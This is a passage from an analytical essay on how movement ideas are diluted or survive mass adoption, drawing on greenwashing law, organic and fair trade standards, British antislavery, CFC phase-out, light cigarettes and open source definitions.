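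Governments' human rights promises provide a broader test of whether public commitments change conduct. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) studied what governments did after ratifying human rights treaties, and called the result "the paradox of empty promises". Ratification often failed to improve a government's conduct and was sometimes associated with worse abuses. But governments with closer links to international campaign groups did tend to improve. The promise seems to have helped mainly where someone could use it to put pressure on the government. Similarly, Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) reports that outside scrutiny was a key influence on whether companies hid their most important environmental damage behind less important figures.

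The banks had made fairly definite promises and had many critics, but they could leave the alliance whenever they wanted. A promise can't bind for long if withdrawing it is cheaper than keeping it, and critics can even make withdrawal more attractive. *Greenwash*, an economic model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, considers an activist who can audit firms and punish those that report only their good points. In the model, more pressure deters greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less about their environmental performance. In the market example, silence has much the same effect as leaving, because a firm that spends 3 on going green can't charge extra if it doesn't tell buyers.

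Courts can penalize companies that don't live up to their environmental claims, but a ruling may change only what a company says. In March 2024 a Dutch court ruled that the airline KLM had misled customers in advertisements about more sustainable flying. KLM could still advertise flights, as long as any claims about its emissions were honest and concrete. The ruling gave customers more accurate information but did not require the airline to emit less.

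### What EU law now forbids

The European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating the wording of environmental claims. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans general claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless the seller can show recognised excellent environmental performance, such as through the EU's ecolabel. The ban covers "climate-friendly packaging", but a company may still write that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if this is true. A company may not describe a whole product as recycled when only the packaging is, or advertise compliance with a rule that also binds all its competitors. Sustainability labels must now come from a public authority or an independently monitored certification scheme.

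The directive also bans companies from calling a product "climate neutral" because of offsetting, which means paying for emission cuts elsewhere. Companies can still make promises about future performance, but they need a detailed, realistic and funded public plan, and an independent expert must check their progress. If the banks had advertised their pledges to consumers under these rules, regulators could have asked to see the plans.

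The law treats "sustainable" as a special case. Excellent environmental performance isn't enough to justify the word, because it also covers social characteristics such as working conditions. The law therefore protects a part of the concept that advertisers had mostly dropped, though this falls well short of the priority the Brundtland Commission gave to the poor.

Misleading claims were already illegal, but regulators normally had to show that a claim was likely to change an average buyer's decision. *Blacklisted In Brussels* (2026), a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that they no longer need this proof for practices on the banned list. Countries must set the maximum fine at 4% of turnover or higher, but 4% may still be too little. If a firm sells only one product, at a price of 50, a 4% fine comes to 2 per unit, which is less than the 3 a greenwasher saves in the market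 example, even if the firm is certain to be caught. However, some countries allow higher fines, and a firm that is caught must also drop the claim. By late October, 21 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of laws implementing the directive. Mondaq's *The EU EmpCo Directive* notes that the rules cover even old stock, although authorities may be lenient with businesses that are trying to comply.

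It is too early to know how companies will respond. The Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026) suggests that silence may become the safest marketing strategy, which would mean more greenhushing. It also reports that Lufthansa has renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare", a change the airline said reflected the new rules. The new name doesn't make the flight any cleaner.

In March 2023, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the Green Claims Directive, to deal with specific claims. It would have required companies to have their evidence independently verified before using a claim. The Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) argued that buyers would then recognise and reward firms that made a genuine effort, which would address the problem in the market example.

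In June 2025, conservative and far-right groups in the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the proposed anti-greenwashing law as too complex and burdensome. Three days before the final negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. A Commission spokesperson cited the burden on 30 million very small businesses, according to ESG Dive. Pioneers Post's *EU anti-greenwashing law torpedoed after Commission’s shock U-turn* (2025) reports that Italy then dropped its support, which left the proposal without a majority among governments.

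The proposal remained pending for more than a year. On 4 November 2026 the Commission listed it among those it intends to withdraw within six months, because governments were unlikely to support it. Loyens & Loeff's *Green Claims Directive Set To Be Withdrawn, But Anti-greenwashing Rules Remain* (2026) notes that it stays formally pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal. The bans in the 2024 directive seem safer. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed a week after listing the withdrawal, would keep the bans on vague claims and on claims of climate neutrality based on offsets, as Miljö & Utveckling's *EU behåller regler mot greenwashing* reports. But companies still don't have to show anyone their evidence before making most specific claims, so others have to catch the false ones afterwards.

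## Organic food and fair trade: weakening an idea by changing its standard

Organic farmers and fair trade groups had a way to check claims long before the EU looked for one. In the United States, anyone who wants to sell carrots as organic must usually satisfy an inspector first. Inspections make it harder to get away with false claims, but they also give companies that dislike the standard a reason to get it changed.

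A movement turns its idea into a label by writing a standard, a set of conditions that a product or organisation must meet. A certifier inspects farms, and those that pass may print a seal on their goods. If the river campaign had done this with "clean water", the dye factory could have used the phrase only by treating its waste, forging a certificate, or persuading the standard's authors to accept untreated waste. Changing the standard would help the factory most, because its claim would then be true under the standard.

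An idea can lose some of its content when it becomes a standard, even if nobody lobbies against that content. An inspector can look for a banned pesticide in a storeroom but can't easily check whether a farm is good for its village. Standards tend to leave out conditions that are hard to check, and people who know only the standard don't notice that they are missing.

Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard compared the two movements in *Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards* (2010). They describe three processes: companies gain influence over the body that sets the standard, that body weakens the standard, and the movement's original critique of the food system gets pushed aside. The first process resembles what Selznick saw at the TVA, although a standard-setter may also give in to companies simply because it wants its label used more widely.

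### The US government takes over the word "organic"

American organic farming came out of the environmental movement of the 1960s. Its farmers gave up synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, and many also objected to industrial agriculture as a whole. By the 1980s they had a patchwork of private and state standards. Howard (2009), in *Consolidation in the North American Organic Food Processing Sector, 1997 to 2007*, notes that the certifiers with the strongest ties to the movement were the most credible.

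The patchwork made trade between states awkward, and many organic farmers and traders wanted a national law. Congress passed one in 1990. It gave the movement the legal protection it had asked for and set up an advisory board that included farmers, food companies, environmentalists and consumer advocates. But the final say over the word "organic" went to the US Department of Agriculture, which mostly served conventional farmers.

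In December 1997 the department published a draft that didn't rule out irradiating organic food, fertilising it with sewage sludge or using genetic engineering. It received 275,603 comments, most of them hostile, and rewrote the draft. The final rule, which took full effect in October 2002, excluded all three.

This is good evidence that a large and loosely informed public can defend an idea's content. People didn't need to know much about soil to object to sewage sludge. But the final rule also had weaknesses that were harder to explain briefly. It left out wider ideals such as small farms, local selling and fair treatment of workers. It also barred certifiers from requiring more than the federal standard for use of their own seals, which, as Howard points out, ended the competition among them to be the strictest.

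Most EU countries let private certifiers go beyond the legal minimum, and German farmers can join associations with much tighter rules. About 11% of EU farmland is organic, compared with less than 1% in the United States. Subsidies probably explain much of that gap, but the European case suggests that stricter labels needn't stop the ordinary organic label from spreading.

The next change came from within the organic industry. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower in Maine, had sued the department for allowing synthetic ingredients in processed organic food. In January 2005 an appeals court agreed with him that the 1990 law forbade them. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, asked Congress to change the law, and Congress did so later that year in a rider, a clause attached to a spending bill. Many of the substances were ordinary ingredients such as leavening agents,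 so shoppers may not have lost much. But the episode showed campaigners that winning in court was no use if the industry could get the law rewritten within a year.

Since then the standard has moved in both directions. In 2017 the advisory board narrowly voted against banning hydroponic crops, which grow in nutrient solution instead of soil, and courts upheld the department's decision to allow them. Many older organic farmers saw this as the loss of their core idea, because they thought organic farming was mainly about looking after the soil. But in 2023 the department adopted stricter animal welfare rules, including more outdoor space for hens, and gave existing egg farms until 2029 to provide it. It had issued similar rules in January 2017 and withdrawn them the following year, after a change of president.

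### Big food companies and bigger farms

Organic sales grew by about 20% a year around the turn of the century. Howard found that a third of North America's 30 largest food processors bought organic brands between 1997 and 2007. Most acquisitions of the pioneering brands came between the first draft of the national organic standard and the date it took full effect. The standard made it cheaper to sell organic food across the country, and government involvement gave the sector some legitimacy.

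Cascadian Farm began as a collective farm in the 1970s, and General Mills bought it in 1999. General Mills kept its own logo off the packaging because, an executive said, Cascadian Farm's heritage meant more to organic shoppers. Howard calls this "stealth" ownership, and it seems to have worked. Whole Foods refused to carry an organic chicken brand too clearly connected to the meat company Tyson, but it kept selling brands whose corporate owners were less visible.

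The use of organic ingredients fell under some new owners, but not all. Coca-Cola's juice brand Odwalla dropped its organic line, and by one estimate the organic share of its ingredients fell below 5%. But Natural Selection Foods, a partnership that included conventional produce giants, switched to selling only organic greens.

The geographer Julie Guthman argued that the farms were changing too. As a graduate student in the 1990s, she studied organic salad mix in northern California with two colleagues. The claims that drew most of the responses, as she summarised them in an interview with Grillot and Larchet (2014), were that organic farming was becoming like conventional farming and that organic growers were splitting into two groups. According to Food First's *Consolidating the Commodity Chain*, larger growers specialised in a few profitable crops and sold through ordinary distributors,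 while smaller ones sold directly to restaurants, at farmers' markets or by subscription.

In a Real Organic Project podcast (*Episode #225*), Guthman recalls that the group began with the hypothesis that agribusiness was taking over much of the organic sector, and that this proved true. Her later work, as UC Santa Cruz (2004) reported, attributed much of the sector's growth to conventional growers who switched to organic, rather than to corporate takeovers. Many feared that the government would ban the pesticides they relied on or worried about the health effects of using them. They brought their technical skills, business contacts and labour practices with them. The result is dilution more than co-optation, since most of these farmers weren't trying to absorb the movement.

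The thesis has less support as a general rule. Lockie and Halpin (2005) surveyed Australian farmers and found little evidence of a neat split between small idealists and large commercial growers. Best (2008) surveyed 973 organic farmers in western Germany and found early signs of what Guthman described. Newer organic farms were somewhat larger and more specialised. A growing share of farmers didn't hold environmentalist views, though the great majority, including the newcomers, still held them.

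California is an unusual place to test the thesis because its farms were already highly industrial. In any region, farming also consolidates more slowly than food processing because it ties up land for long periods and exposes investors to pests and bad weather. Howard therefore thinks his findings strongly support the thesis for processing, while its application to farms outside California remains disputed.

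A large organic farm that follows the rules still avoids most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers. If avoiding them was the core idea, "organic" has kept most of its content. It has lost much more if the aim was to replace industrial agriculture, though not all the founders shared that aim.

### Fair trade lets in Starbucks and Nestlé

Fair trade began with the complaint that small farmers in poor countries got too little for their crops and had no power over buyers. The first fair trade coffee label appeared in the Netherlands in 1988. Buyers had to pay a minimum price, buy from democratic cooperatives of small farmers, and pay up to 60% of the price before the harvest. In 1997, national labelling groups formed an international body, now called Fairtrade International, whose American member was TransFair USA.

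At first, an American company had to buy at least 5% of its supply of a product on fair trade terms before it could use the label. TransFair dropped this rule by 2000, when Starbucks joined with fair trade purchases of less than 1% of its coffee. In 2005 Nestlé obtained the label in Britain for one instant coffee, a tiny part of its business. Small companies that sold only fair trade products felt that the big ones were getting a good reputation for very little fair trade business.

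They had a point, but so did TransFair. A company that sells 100,000 tonnes of coffee and buys 1% of it on fair trade terms buys 1,000 tonnes. A dedicated roaster that sells 200 tonnes does five times less for fair trade farmers, even though all its coffee is fair trade. Starbucks also increased its purchases, to about a tenth of its coffee by 2009. Worldwide fair trade sales rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion in little more than a decade, according to Jaffee and Howard (2016), in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*

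In *Weak Coffee* (2012), Jaffee argues that this growth came with co-optation. TransFair earned licence fees on the volume each company sold, so it had a financial reason to please the largest ones. Unlike most of its European counterparts, it also gave movement organisations little part in its governance. By 2011, nearly all the small and medium-sized companies committed to fair trade had left TransFair.

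### The minimum price

Some of the loss came from inflation rather than corporate pressure. The 1988 minimum price of $1.26 per pound of coffee wasn't linked to inflation, so this part of the standard weakened every year the price stayed the same, without anyone having to change it. Bacon, in *Who decides what is fair in fair trade?*, found that the minimum price lost 41% of its real value between 1988 and 2008.

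Doherty and Davies (2012), in *Where now for fair trade*, object that this flaw existed from the beginning, well before big companies arrived. They add that the minimum price was still far above market prices for much of this time. Bacon also judges that fair trade generally offered small farmers a better deal than rival labels, though a worse one than it once had.

But some companies did resist a correction to the minimum price. Latin American cooperative leaders asked Bacon to calculate how much value the minimum had lost, and used his work to campaign for an increase. Several firms and national labelling groups objected, but the farmers helped to win a rise of 7% to 11%. This was far too little to restore the original value, since Jaffee and Howard calculated that the minimum needed to reach $2.70 by 2014. In 2023 Fairtrade International raised the minimum for the main type of arabica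 coffee from $1.40 to $1.80. Market prices passed $4 early in 2025, which made the minimum irrelevant for a while, but farmers need it most when prices fall.

Doherty and Davies also reviewed the other founding principles and concluded that worries about dilution were probably justified. In 2008, the international body suspended its requirements for advance payment and traceability in several commodities. Buyers had promised long-term relationships, but many contracts lasted only one growing season. Some of the problems also occurred in supply chains run by dedicated fair trade companies, so the arrival of multinationals can't be the whole cause.

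### Plantations and the 2011 split

The worst dispute was over plantations, where hired workers rather than small farmers grow the crops. The international system already allowed them for tea, bananas and some other crops, but not for coffee or cocoa. In September 2011 TransFair, by then renamed Fair Trade USA, announced that it would leave the system at the end of the year and open its label to plantations for any crop. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, argued that hired workers were "the poorest of the poor" and that fair trade was leaving them out.

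By the two-list test, the American label had lost one of the founders' conditions, since "fair trade" coffee no longer had to come from small farmers. But Rice justified the change by appealing to the movement's own purpose. The change could count as learning if certification helped hired workers more than it hurt small farmers.

Research supports part of his case. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) studied Costa Rican coffee between 1999 and 2014. Certified mills received higher prices, especially when world prices were low. Farm owners earned more, middlemen earned less, and unskilled workers gained nothing. A 2018 review of several kinds of agricultural certification, by Oya and colleagues, found that certified farmers earned about 11% more from the certified crop, but with no clear rise in their households' total income. Wages were lower in certified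 production than elsewhere.

Rice seems right that fair trade had done little for hired workers, but the evidence gives no strong reason to think certifying their employers would fix this. Jaffee and Howard also judged that Fair Trade USA had the least rigorous rules for hired labour of the American fair trade labels.

The small farmers' main objection was that they already grew more than they could sell on fair trade terms. In 2011 certified small farmers' organisations sold only 31% of their harvests on those terms. If certification costs 5 cents a pound and fair trade buyers pay 20 cents a pound above the market price, a farmer who grows 1,000 pounds of coffee pays $50 for certification but earns the extra 20 cents only on the pounds those buyers take.

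| Share sold on fair trade terms | Extra income | Cost of certification | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $50 | $150 |
| 62% | $124 | $50 | $74 |
| 31% | $62 | $50 | $12 |
| 15.5% | $31 | $50 | -$19 |

When the share is 31%, the farmer gains $12. A big new buyer that doubles the share to 62% raises the gain about sixfold, but if plantations take over half the existing demand, the farmer loses money by being in the scheme. The same farmer could therefore welcome Starbucks and oppose plantations.

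Growth can also reduce the benefits of fair trade to producers. Alain de Janvry and colleagues show in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015) that cooperatives have a reason to keep joining as long as certification pays. If demand doesn't keep up, each sells a smaller share of its output on fair trade terms, until little of the gain is left. Records from an association of Central American cooperatives were consistent with this account, with average benefits close to zero over the years studied.

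### Fighting a standard with another standard

Some farmers and companies responded by starting stricter labels. The Latin American network of fair trade farmers created the Small Producer Symbol, which reached American shops in 2012. The producers own it, so a company can't easily gain control. By the sixth year, a company must buy at least 25% of its volume under the label. Fairtrade International also launched its own American label after the split, and a Swiss certifier already offered one called Fair for Life. Jaffee and Howard found large differences among the four labels.

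| Label | Plantation crops | Minimum purchases by a company | Minimum price | Small producers' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | All | None | International level | None in governance |
| Fairtrade America | Some, but not coffee or cocoa | None | International level | 36% of board seats |
| Fair for Life | All | Yes | Negotiated | None in governance |
| Small Producer Symbol | None | 5%, rising to 25% | Above international level | Full ownership |

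In forestry, tuna fishing and green building, industry or other groups had responded to a strict label by starting weaker ones. In American fair trade, however, the newer labels were stricter than the original in many respects. The strictest, the Small Producer Symbol, remained very small, with 60 producer groups and nine licensed companies. Jaffee and Howard concluded that, among the four labels, the stricter ones were generally smaller.

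Part of the problem is that shoppers can't easily tell strict labels from weak ones. Fair Trade USA allowed a version of its seal on products with only 20% fair trade content, and a survey found that most people saw no difference between this version and the full seal. As with green claims, a producer that meets expensive conditions needs buyers who can tell that it has.

Organic farmers have tried something similar. Since private certifiers can't define "organic" more strictly than the federal rule does, the Real Organic Project offers an additional label to farms that already have the federal one and requires them to grow crops in soil. Another label, Regenerative Organic Certified, adds conditions on soil health, animal welfare and the treatment of workers. These labels put back some of what the federal rule left out, but only for farmers willing to pay for a second inspection and shoppers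 who know what the labels mean.

Large companies have sometimes left fair trade after the movement accommodated them. Cadbury moved its main chocolate brand to its parent company's sustainability scheme in 2016, and Nestlé dropped Fairtrade for KitKat in Britain in 2020, switching to a label that requires no minimum price. The EU's new rules on sustainability labels should make it harder for companies to invent labels that nobody checks, but they don't require labels to include a minimum price or any of fair trade's other founding conditions.

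### When a weaker standard does more good

Jaffee and Howard acknowledge that a weak standard can still do a lot if it applies to a large volume. Suppose a strict standard produces yearly benefits worth 10 per hectare and farmers adopt it on 100 hectares, while a weaker one produces 4 per hectare and they adopt it on 1,000. The weaker standard then produces 4,000 a year in total, compared with 1,000 for the strict one.

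| Situation | Calculation | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard only | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Weak standard only | 1,000 × 4 | 4,000 |
| Weak standard, already met on 750 hectares | 250 × 4 | 1,000 |
| Both, on separate land | 100 × 10 + 900 × 4 | 4,600 |

In the simplest comparison, the weak standard does four times as much good as the strict one. That is a reason for people who want less pesticide in rivers to take it seriously, even if it offends them. But companies like standards that their suppliers already meet, and certifying a farm that changes nothing produces no benefit. If 750 of the 1,000 hectares already complied, the weak standard would achieve no more than the strict one.

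The strict standard might also spread. If its area grew by 20% a year while the weak one's stayed at 1,000 hectares, its yearly benefit would overtake the weak standard's after eight years, and its total benefit would catch up after about 14 harvests. But a strict standard may never grow that fast for that long, partly because of price. Guthman notes in *How the organic foods movement has grown, evolved, and suffered* (2014) that growers won't convert to organic farming if shoppers can't or won't pay more.

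The benefit of a weak standard may not stay at 4 per hectare either. Once a label depends on large companies, they can ask for further concessions, and some conditions lose value without anyone changing them. If the benefit fell by 41%, as the minimum coffee price did, it would be about 2.4 per hectare. The weak standard would still have the higher total, at 2,360, but by a much smaller margin.

Keeping both standards gives the best result in the table, but only if shoppers can tell them apart and the weaker one doesn't take the strict farms' customers. A law that reserves a single word for the weaker standard makes this harder. American organic farmers who want to promise more have to explain to shoppers why "organic" isn't enough.

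Adding up the benefits also assumes that they are comparable. A small farmer's vote in a cooperative and a plantation worker's protection from a dangerous pesticide both matter, but there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other, and they go to different people. Jaffee and Howard trace much of the fair trade dispute to a disagreement over whether the movement existed mainly to give small farmers more power or to improve conditions on large farms.

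Both standards also don't affect most land. If the region has 100,000 hectares, a pesticide law with a benefit of only 0.05 per hectare would produce a total of 5,000, more than the two labels combined. Guthman wants changes to pesticide regulation and farm subsidies for this sort of reason. She says many growers would like to try using fewer chemicals, but "with organics you're either all in or all out." It isn't clear whether labels make such laws less likely by satisfying the people who care most, or more likely by getting shoppers interested in how farmers grow their food.

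## Movements whose central demand survived mass adoption

Sustainability, organic food and fair trade are standard examples of dilution, and people study them partly because they suspect that growth weakened them. Cases chosen this way can show how an idea loses its content, but not how often growth causes the loss. Suppose 100 movements grow quickly and 100 stay small, and 20 in each group lose their central demand, so growth makes no difference. A researcher who looks only at the 20 fast-growing movements that lost their demand will still find rapid growth in every case, and may well blame it for the loss.

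The examples of antislavery, ozone protection and tobacco control are biased the opposite way, because people cite them as successes. Readers can use them to see that a demand can survive mass adoption and to look for what might have protected it, but not to estimate how often demands survive.

### What a fair sample would look like

A fair sample would start from a list made without knowing how the movements turned out, such as every national group that published a demand in a given decade. Researchers would record what each demand ruled out at the start and again ten and thirty years later, separately for members, newspapers and governments. They would then compare the movements that grew quickly with those that didn't.

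Nobody seems to have done this for the content of ideas. The nearest attempts concern political influence. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) mentions Gamson's random sample of American groups, a study of the 58 largest American civic membership organisations, and a list of 34 movement families that appeared in the *New York Times* during the twentieth century. Any of these could be a starting point, although the last two favour movements that became prominent.

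Most research has used a narrower selection of movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from 2001 to 2009, which covered 54 movements or organisations. Of these, 31 belonged to five large American families: labour, Black civil rights, feminism, nativism and environmentalism. Only 3 of 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism found little or no political influence, while 13 of 30 analyses of all the others found weak, no or negative influence. The findings on influence depended heavily on which movements were studied, and findings on dilution could too.

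A fair sample would also have to be large. If 50% of fast-growing movements lost their central demand and 30% of the others did, researchers would need roughly 90 movements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Gamson's sample had 53 in total.

### British antislavery

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 but kept slavery in its colonies. In 1823 campaigners founded a national society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery, which sought better treatment now and freedom at some later date. *I Am a Man, Your Brother* describes how Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker, attacked this approach in her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She thought campaigners had wasted enough time petitioning Parliament, and wanted people to stop buying sugar grown by slaves.

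The movement grew unevenly. It raised nearly 800 petitions in its first campaign but only 217 in 1828. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) reports 5,484 petitions between November 1830 and April 1831. The demand became stricter during this revival. In 1830 the women's society in Birmingham resolved to stop its yearly donation unless the national society gave up the word "gradual". Women's societies had provided more than a fifth of the national society's income the year before. The national society changed its name seven weeks after the resolution.

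Jones gives much of the credit to provincial campaigners more generally, including a Yorkshire association of Protestant congregations that had called for immediate abolition since 1829. In Edinburgh in October 1830, the minister Andrew Thomson objected to asking for abolition at the "earliest practicable period", because slavery's defenders would always place that period in the future. A petition for immediate abolition then collected 22,000 signatures there, compared with 1,000 for a gradualist one.

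In 1831 the national society set up the Agency Committee, which sent lecturers around the country. Each lecturer had to accept that slavery was an offence against God and should end at once and permanently. One of the committee's organisers later estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to about 1,200 in a year. Jones can't confirm this estimate but finds it plausible. The movement's demand had become stricter, since a plan to free people over several decades was acceptable in 1823 but not in 1831.

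Joining through congregations may have helped keep the demand intact. In November and December 1830, about 2,200 of the 2,600 petitions came from congregations outside the Church of England. Their members already met every week under a minister who could explain the demand, so they didn't have to learn it from other newcomers.

Campaigners also pressed parliamentary candidates to say whether they would vote for "immediate and entire abolition". Ministers in Hull warned voters not to accept general declarations or evasive replies. In the December 1832 election, voters elected 134 members pledged to abolition from England and Wales, and perhaps 78 sympathetic ones from Scotland and Ireland.

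The law Parliament passed in August 1833 fell well short of the pledge. It freed the youngest children when it took effect in 1834, but made most other enslaved people "apprentices", who had to work largely unpaid for their former owners for up to six years. The owners received £20 million in compensation, or about £25 for each of roughly 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing. Gloucestershire County Council's *Heroes of Abolition* describes the result as gradual, compensated emancipation, although the campaigners had already dropped the word "gradual" from their name.

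Apprenticeship was a compromise rather than a dilution of the demand, because many campaigners refused to call it freedom. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker from Birmingham, investigated conditions in the West Indies and published his findings. Public pressure helped to end apprenticeship in 1838, two years early for field workers. The owners kept their compensation, but it is less clear that the demand had ruled out paying them. One leader had told voters to reject any "stickler about indemnities", while the Agency Committee's creed didn't mention money.

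Along with the campaigners' methods, outside events helped make the demand stricter and helped it succeed. At Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. About 540 of them died, as did 14 white people, and white colonists then destroyed chapels and put missionaries on trial. This persuaded many British churchgoers that they couldn't trust the planters to carry out any gradual reform. The reform of Parliament in 1832 also helped, because the next election halved the number of members who supported the West Indian planters.

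### From half the CFCs to all of them

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They called for an end to CFC releases. Many American consumers stopped buying the spray cans, but the cause never had a mass membership like antislavery's. It is therefore better evidence about governments adopting a demand than about a movement growing.

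Governments began with a partial measure, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Halving emissions of a gas that stays in the air for decades doesn't stop it from building up. Suppose emissions add 100 units a year and natural processes remove 15. If emissions fell to 50, the amount in the air would still grow by 35 units a year, and only an 85% cut would keep it steady.

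In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out these CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. These changes restored everything that had been cut from the demand in 1987. The treaty made this easier by requiring regular scientific reviews and letting members tighten existing limits by a vote, without each country having to ratify the change. The scientific evidence also became much stronger soon after the signing, when researchers linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole.

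The industry had less reason to keep fighting than the planters did. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut them as well. A government whose only aim was to be "ozone-friendly" could have ignored this problem.

### "Light" cigarettes

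By the 1960s, health authorities in Britain and the United States had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Campaigners wanted people to stop smoking or never start. Tobacco companies instead offered "light" cigarettes, which let worried smokers feel they had done something about the danger.

Cigarette companies put tiny holes in the filters, so that air diluted the smoke when a machine tested the cigarette. Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply to get the nicotine they were used to. A cigarette with a low tar rating could therefore give its smoker nearly as much tar as an ordinary cigarette.

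Health officials had also spent years advising people who couldn't quit to choose low-tar brands, so the demand's own supporters risked diluting it. In 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarettes had reduced disease. The European Union banned words such as "light" on packets from 2003, and the United States followed in 2010. Companies switched to colours such as gold and silver, which smokers quickly learned to recognise.

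The campaigners' demand survived this and grew to include smoke-free workplaces and bans on advertising. In 2003 governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 requires them to protect health policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The article's guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes. In the river town, a similar rule would keep the factory off any board that sets limits on its waste.

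Governments follow the article unevenly, and China's government owns the world's largest cigarette maker. The share of adults worldwide who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in the early 2020s, but how much the treaty contributed is hard to say. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019 that they found no evidence that it sped up the fall in cigarette consumption. The treaty suggests that a strict demand can survive official adoption, but it is weaker evidence that adoption alone changes what people do.

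Strictness can also have drawbacks. Campaigners now disagree about whether to recommend vaping to smokers who can't quit. Those who remember "light" cigarettes have good reason to be suspicious, but they could end up rejecting a product that really is less harmful.

### Free software becomes "open source"

The result is more mixed in software. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman started a project to write "free software", which anyone may run, study, change and share. He thought withholding these freedoms was wrong. In 1998 some people who liked the method but found the moral argument bad for business began to call it "open source". They founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which published a definition with ten conditions.

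Nearly all the practical conditions survived. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't meet the definition. The moral claim mostly disappeared, because a company can release some of its programs as open source and keep the rest closed without violating the definition. Most commercial software now contains some open source code, so "open source" spread much further than Stallman's argument did. People who wanted closed software to disappear lost their main demand, though those who joined for the right to change programs lost little.

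The OSI couldn't secure a trademark on "open source", so it has to rely on its reputation to defend the term's meaning. This has sometimes been enough. In 2018 the database company MongoDB submitted a licence for the OSI's approval that put heavy conditions on firms offering its software as a service, but withdrew it the next year after strong objections. The OSI has had less success with Meta, which called its Llama AI models open source even though their licence restricted some uses.

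In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems. Developers must share the code and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They must also describe the training data in detail, but needn't release all of it. Critics objected that people can't fully study or rebuild a system without its data. Supporters replied that developers often can't legally share medical records or copyrighted text, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful system. Meta also disputed the definition, but it wanted more freedom to restrict its models.

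It is hard to say whether the OSI diluted its definition of open source by not requiring the release of training data for AI models. The 1998 definition required source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and people disagree about what that means for a trained model. If that form includes the training data, the OSI has dropped a requirement, but if the parameters and code are enough, it has applied the old requirement to something new.

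### What a radical wing does for moderates

Heyrick's side won by getting the moderates to adopt its demand. Another common argument for having a radical wing is that it makes the moderates look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical tactics, a radical agenda, both or neither.

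In two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group. The radical tactics in the climate experiment included throwing stones at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Each increase is only about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical agenda, which in the climate experiment was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

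Participants seem to have found the moderates less extreme by contrast. They read about both groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have made this contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life. The radicals' tactics also reduced support for their own group. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by a team that included Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the protesters' causes.

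All these experiments measured support or identification, not what participants thought the demand meant. A participant may like the moderate group more and still not know what its demand rules out. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics didn't affect people's answers to wider questions, such as whether they would eat less meat. Heyrick also differed from the moderates mainly in her agenda, and differences in agenda had no effect on support in the experiments. They therefore give little reason to expect a strict wing to preserve an idea, though they don't show that it can't.

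### Conditions that may help a demand survive

The histories suggest five conditions that might protect a demand, but each has exceptions, and so few cases can't show which matter most.

A demand may last longer if there is a yes-or-no test for whether someone has met it. For example, a country that still makes CFCs for spray cans hasn't phased them out. Simple prohibitions also helped mobilise the 275,603 comments on the draft American organic standard. But a member of Parliament could say yes to the immediate abolition of slavery in December 1832 and vote for apprenticeship eight months later. Tobacco control has also survived without a single yes-or-no test.

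It may also help if one body controls the definition and can refuse the label to those who don't meet it, as the OSI has tried to do. But this depends on which body has control. The US Department of Agriculture controls the legal meaning of "organic" and stops certifiers from requiring more than its standards for their own seals. British antislavery managed without a controlling body, and from June 1832 it had two competing national societies.

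Independent verification helped protect the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, which suggested illegal production. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. But verification protects a demand only if inspectors measure the right thing. Cigarette tar ratings, for example, came from a standard test that measured what a machine inhaled rather than what smokers inhaled.

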